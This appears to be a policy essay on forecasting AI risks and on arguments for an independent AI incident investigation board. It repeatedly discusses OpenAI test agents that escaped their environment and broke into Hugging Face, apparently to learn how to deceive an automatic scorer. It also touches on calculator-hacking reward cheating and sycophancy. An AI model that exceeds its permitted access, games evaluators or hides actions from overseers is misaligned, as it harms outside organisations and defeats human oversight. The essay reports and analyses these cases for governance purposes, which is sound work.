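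*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses another approach, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it, so the network can represent errors that two agents share. Analysts can update it after a test or an incident, but someone has to supply all the conditional probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate well.

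Insurers need numbers too, and they can't wait for decades of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using scores from performance tests as a substitute for a loss history. It argues that past losses go out of date quickly because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. It also reports that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in one provider's model could therefore cause losses at thousands of companies at once, like the problem of the airline's two copies but on a much larger scale.

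### Whether the forecasts work

Researchers have tested whether STPA finds more hazards than older methods. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse the software of a train door, a car's brakes and a collision-avoidance system. The students who used STPA took longer but found a wider range of safety requirements than those who used fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis. In the latter method, the analyst examines the parts one by one. Sardar Sulaman and colleagues compared it with STPA on a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found mostly the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures. These results give some reason to prefer STPA for software and some reason to use both methods. The studies counted hazards on paper and did not measure whether those hazards later led to accidents.

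In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model will misbehave, using only a small test. For each query, they estimated the probability of a bad answer. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero, so the test can be informative even if nothing goes wrong. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to the riskier ones that a larger sample would contain.

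The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on the 3/n rule, which gives the same answer for every test of a given size without failures. Across all sample sizes for misuse, their method underestimated the worst risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. But the "deployment" was a larger batch of the same kind of queries, so these results don't cover fraudsters who change their messages after each refusal.

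In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and finalised their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

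The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. A standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The predicted and actual rates also correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous rates would continue, partly because many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as before. Its largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The main cause was probably that the simulation did not reproduce the real working environment closely enough.

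OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to the company's other safety tests. The main study left out traffic from businesses that connect the models to their own software, so it provides little evidence about how a system such as an airline's refund agent would behave.

A third line of research starts from past reports. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used 9,964 reports from a NASA database where pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report safety problems. They gave a language model an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and asked it for a combination of causes and a story connecting them. They judged how realistic each result was by comparing it with the most similar of 1,993 reports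 they had set aside.

The best configuration did better than random combinations of causes but not significantly better than older search programs. Thirteen percent of its scenarios were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome. Unlike the older programs, the tool can write the story, which an analyst may find useful. Mascia and colleagues say their tool doesn't predict how likely an event is. Their measure of realism also favours scenarios that resemble the past, so a new kind of accident would score badly. Nobody could yet build the same tool for AI agents, because there is no comparable collection of near misses.

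None of these studies compared a forecast with the AI incidents that followed it. Williams and colleagues came closest, but they counted undesirable replies, most of which harm nobody. Jackson and colleagues list validating risk models among the field's open problems. The airline could run a small test by dating its list of scenarios before launch and checking a year later how many of the wrong refunds it had found matched a scenario on the list.

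## Arguments for and against an independent investigation board for AI

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no American agency had the job of finding out why. Two months later Congress still had not defined an AI incident in law or decided who should investigate one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Before the break-in, Dixon and Frase (2024) had already recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, they compared how health care, transport and cybersecurity learn from incidents. They found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, whereas transport had boards that looked for root causes.

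The argument for such a board has four premises:

1. Serious AI incidents have causes that investigators can find.
2. Developers will not reliably find and publish those causes on their own.
3. An independent body with legal powers would.
4. Developers, regulators and others would act on what it published.

### Can investigators find the causes?

Investigators of an AI incident may have no stable system to examine, whereas the wreckage of an aircraft stays in a hangar until investigators have finished with it. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and the same model can respond differently to the same request. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

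An AI model is a set of files, so anyone who keeps a copy can run it again, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. Investigators would also need the instructions, tools and logs that went with the model, and a law could require these to be kept.

Randomness in a model's behaviour makes investigation harder but not impossible. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Testing whether one line in the instructions doubles the rate, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, takes many more. They would need about 47,000 runs with the line and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Common behaviour takes far fewer runs to study. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board joined the attack, so investigators who could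 rebuild the test and use the model would probably have seen something similar quite soon.

Causes in training are harder to find. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI had all the data but could say only that several changes may have combined to cause it. A board might do no better, but it could still find out why a test was connected to the internet, who saw the alerts and why they let the test continue. It could answer those questions from records and interviews, without a theory of how models learn. The premise is therefore sound for causes in an organisation and its test set-up, but doubtful for some causes inside the model.

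### Would developers do it themselves?

Developers can reasonably answer that they already investigate and disclose their own incidents. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack two days after an internal alert. Anthropic went through its own transcripts and published three incidents that outsiders had not known about. Both companies then invited METR to review what had happened. The industry also has a body for such matters, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the most capable models. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recognises that the right people need timely warning of risks.

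This shows that some companies will disclose some incidents. It doesn't show that they will do so when disclosure is more damaging to them, or that less cooperative companies will disclose anything. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a voluntary system creates a perverse incentive, because companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that watched what happened to OpenAI that summer could conclude that it should disclose less.

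They also listed questions that OpenAI's first account left unanswered, including how hard the agents' isolated environment had been to escape, what incentives the agents had, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how the company would restart its tests safely. OpenAI and the outside reviewers answered several of these questions in August. But the agreed scope of the review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public had only the company's word on how well they worked.

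### What companies must report

A government that distrusts voluntary disclosure could require companies to report incidents, which would be cheaper than setting up a board. Several governments already do this, and Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Does it cover near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
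| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after somebody steals or alters a model; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds as California | 72 hours | Only some deception |

The European deadlines in the table apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under a separate rule. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that uses California's definition.

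California's law was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Deception was the only possible ground for reporting the attack, because nobody had died or been injured and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

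An incident must meet three conditions to fall under the deception clause. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the attack arguably met the condition about tests, because OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide what they did. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties.

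Later in August the outside reviewers reported that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how to deceive an automatic scorer. This strengthens the case that the incident involved deception, but the official had already testified. Arnold and Llerena had objected that the law requires a company to report an incident only if it already knows what the incident means, although the purpose of reporting is to help people find that out.

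California would have learned little from a report in any case. A report must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but perhaps without details that the company calls trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary.

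A more serious defect is that these definitions do not clearly cover near misses. When OpenAI's staff investigated agents that were using an improvised message board in June, the agents had not yet harmed anybody, so the definitions did not clearly require a report. Under a similar rule, nuclear plants would have to report meltdowns but not broken generators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It also notes that no definition was universally accepted as of July 2025.

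Legislators can and should fix the definitions, because a board can't investigate incidents it never hears about. Even then, a government learns from a report only that something happened. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

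### Would a board do better?

AI incidents may be too numerous and too varied for one board to investigate. Dixon and Frase found that by September 2023 the AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. No single team could know enough about all the incidents from one two-month period that year, which included an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that gave harmful advice, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

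No board investigates everything, though. The nuclear precursor programme screens out about 85 percent of the reports it receives, and other bodies already investigate road crashes. An AI board could limit itself to serious incidents that no other body covers. It would be best to write the rule before the next incident, so that nobody can accuse the board of choosing its targets. It could cover, for example, every case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That would have included the Hugging Face attack and the three incidents Anthropic published in July, a manageable number of cases.

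Finding experts would be harder, because the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that trained it, and a government would struggle to match their pay. The transport board handles this problem with its party system, which would transfer to AI fairly well, except that the developer may be the only party that has ever seen the model, so no other party could check its claims. A board could bring in researchers from METR, universities or government institutes to check them. It would also need the power to decide which tests the developer runs and to observe them. Engineers from a rival AI company would be better-informed critics, but the developer would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets.

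The need for candour also conflicts with legal liability. An engineer who ignored an alert will speak freely only if what they say cannot be used in court. But people the company harmed have a right to sue, and a state may want to prosecute. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, raised this problem when the government was planning a similar board for cyberattacks. He told a conference in 2021 that transport accidents almost always come from inadvertent errors, so everyone wants to prevent the next one, but a cyberattack is a crime. Investigators normally publish their findings, while prosecutors normally keep theirs secret, and SC Magazine quotes Hart as saying there is "no precedent for an agency that does both."

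With AI, Hart's objection applies in full when a criminal uses a model to rob a bank, and the police should lead the investigation. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, so that case resembles an air crash more than an ordinary hack. A board could begin with such accidents and leave deliberate misuse to others.

The liability problem remains even for accidents. One possible solution is a safe harbour, a rule that spares a company some penalties if it reports early and honestly. GovAI recommends trying this. The rule would need careful drafting, because a company should not be able to escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it promptly. The transport board's rules are narrower. They limit the release of cockpit recordings and keep the board's reports out of civil suits for damages, but victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. An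 AI board could copy those rules, add the protection for witness statements that ICAO's rules call for, and leave the company's liability unchanged.

A national board's legal powers also end at the country's border. Scott Shackelford, a cybersecurity scholar who spoke alongside Hart, attributed part of the transport board's success to a worldwide network of similar boards. ICAO's rules determine which country investigates a crash and who may take part, but AI has no equivalent. An American board might be unable to question a foreign developer whose AI agent had attacked an American hospital. Some cooperation is still possible without a treaty, since the EU AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

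### Would anyone act on its reports?

AI companies release new models faster than investigators finish reports. OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, less than two months after disclosing the break-in. A board that took twelve months, ICAO's target for a final report, would have published its findings when few people still used the model it had investigated.

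Investigators can partly address this problem by sharing findings before the final report, as the transport board did with Uber. Many causes also outlast the model involved. A company that lets tests continue after a warning will probably do the same with its next model, unless somebody makes it change. Findings about behavior specific to one model go out of date much sooner, so a board should publish those first.

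Secrecy is another obstacle, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or a competitor. More than 70 experts discussed a similar worry in the spring of 2021, at a workshop on creating an equivalent of the transport board for cybersecurity. The resulting report, the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, accepts that adversaries would study anything such a board published, but still recommends publishing as widely as possible and restricting only the sensitive reports or sections. That seems right for AI too. Arnold and Llerena observed that, within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, outsiders and employees of rival companies were publicly asking useful questions about it, which they could not have done if the facts had stayed in a government office.

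A board can't force anyone to follow its advice. The aviation regulator's slow response after the Potomac collision shows how long a recipient can resist a recommendation, even after 67 deaths. AI developers might act faster because changing a test procedure is cheaper than refitting thousands of aircraft. Recommending that they slow down or delay a profitable model would be a much better test of whether they follow advice that a board can't enforce, but nobody has tried this.

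### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a cybersecurity board modelled on the transport board. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022. Its 15 members came from government agencies and from companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks, and they kept their other jobs. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, a senior official from the department chaired it, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

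The Belfer report had warned about that last point, predicting that companies would not fully cooperate with a voluntary board and that, without subpoena power, investigating any incident less prominent than SolarWinds would be nearly impossible. It also argued that an inquiry by a company, or by a firm it hires, cannot replace an independent investigation, because companies that volunteer information tend to leave out whatever makes them look bad. These conclusions are those of the report's three authors and do not represent a consensus of the workshop.

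The board completed three reviews.

| Published | Subject | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A flaw in Log4j, a free program built into a vast amount of other software | Vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers | Login codes sent by text message are too easy to intercept |
| April 2024 | Chinese spies' theft of email from Microsoft's customers, including US officials | The intrusion was preventable, and Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul |

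The Microsoft review is the best evidence for an AI board. The spies had used a stolen digital key to break into mailboxes, and in September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained it. In November Microsoft admitted to the review board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the published explanation only in March 2024, after the review board had repeatedly asked when it would do so. Without the review board, customers might have gone on believing that Microsoft knew what had gone wrong.

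Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the spies got the key. The board could still explain why the key was valid years after Microsoft should have retired it, and why the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Similarly, an AI board might be able to explain a company's decisions even if it had no evidence about the origin of a model's behaviour.

Microsoft cooperated even though the board could not compel it, so the Belfer report was too pessimistic about voluntary cooperation, at least in a famous case. The company also acted on the result, and its president told a congressional committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. However, the US government was one of Microsoft's largest customers, which gave the company a reason to please the board. An AI start-up might not have the same reason.

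The board's independence was much weaker. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it began with Log4j and never reviewed SolarWinds. Its industry members worked for competitors or customers of the companies under review. For the Microsoft review, another member had to stand in for the deputy chair, who worked at Google.

In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would still have kept the board inside the department. Congress did not pass the bill. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had been investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, and the dismissals ended that review.

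Trump has repeatedly tried to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding, but the board has survived because Congress created it by law and kept funding it. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed only because of a president's order, so the next president's officials could dismiss all its members with a memo. The cyber board's record supports the premise that an outside body can find and publish what a company won't. It also suggests that an AI board's place in government and who can dismiss its members matter at least as much as whether it can issue subpoenas.

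### The proposals of 2026

Calls for an investigation began within days of OpenAI's disclosure. A coalition of AI policy groups and researchers asked the Trump administration to open an independent inquiry with help from outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published an open letter calling for Congress to investigate instead. Both letters concerned a single incident, but by September the proposals had become more general.

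GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its brief on 18 September. It made seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
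6. Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Air accident investigators rarely have to work out whose aircraft crashed, but identifying who is responsible for an AI agent can be harder, and the recommendation about identifying agents addresses this problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. If OpenAI had been less willing to investigate, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents they were.

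GovAI's list covers more than a board would, including reporting, evidence and follow-up, but its summary does not specify who would investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that a group of experts had called for a new federal investigative agency. At the end of the month the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Toh wanted the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation.

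| Proposal | Who would investigate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Independent investigators, whenever an incident is serious enough | Could start before anyone builds a new agency | Depends on who picks and pays them |
| Experts' call for an agency | A permanent federal body | Could build up staff and experience | Needs a new law, a budget and protection from interference |
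| Brennan Center | Congress | Already has subpoena power | Politicians' priorities change, and hearings tend to look for blame |

Congress can find important facts, as it did in its inquiry into the 737 MAX, but it is poorly suited to taking blame-free testimony. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" before holding his planned inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hawley may have been right, but an OpenAI engineer who read that would want a lawyer before answering questions.

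GovAI's approach is probably the most practical place to start, as long as the government, rather than the developer, chooses the investigators, sets the questions and controls publication. Otherwise it would only require every company to arrange something like OpenAI's outside review. If investigations became frequent, a permanent board would make more sense because it would not have to assemble a new team each time.

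The White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful AI models has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happen before a model's release, people familiar with it told Axios. Officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it. The White House said it was still working with the industry on how to put the framework into practice.

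Members of Congress have introduced several bills that deal with AI incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in June, would have some developers report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An audit checks whether a company follows its procedures, so it could reveal weaknesses before an incident but would not explain one afterwards.

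Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models and require companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If the department also investigated those incidents, it might have to explain why it had not shut a model down. Congress took the transport board out of the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict of interest.

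The closest proposal to an investigation board is a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in November to create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Combining the two subjects makes some sense, since the Hugging Face attack involved both. But it could also create Hart's problem, because the same staff would investigate accidents, where they need companies to speak openly, and crimes, where the evidence may have to stay secret.

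The parties still disagree about whether AI needs new rules. In early December, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Neither party would have to give up its position on regulation to support a board that only investigated and made recommendations, which may be why the November bill attracted sponsors from both.
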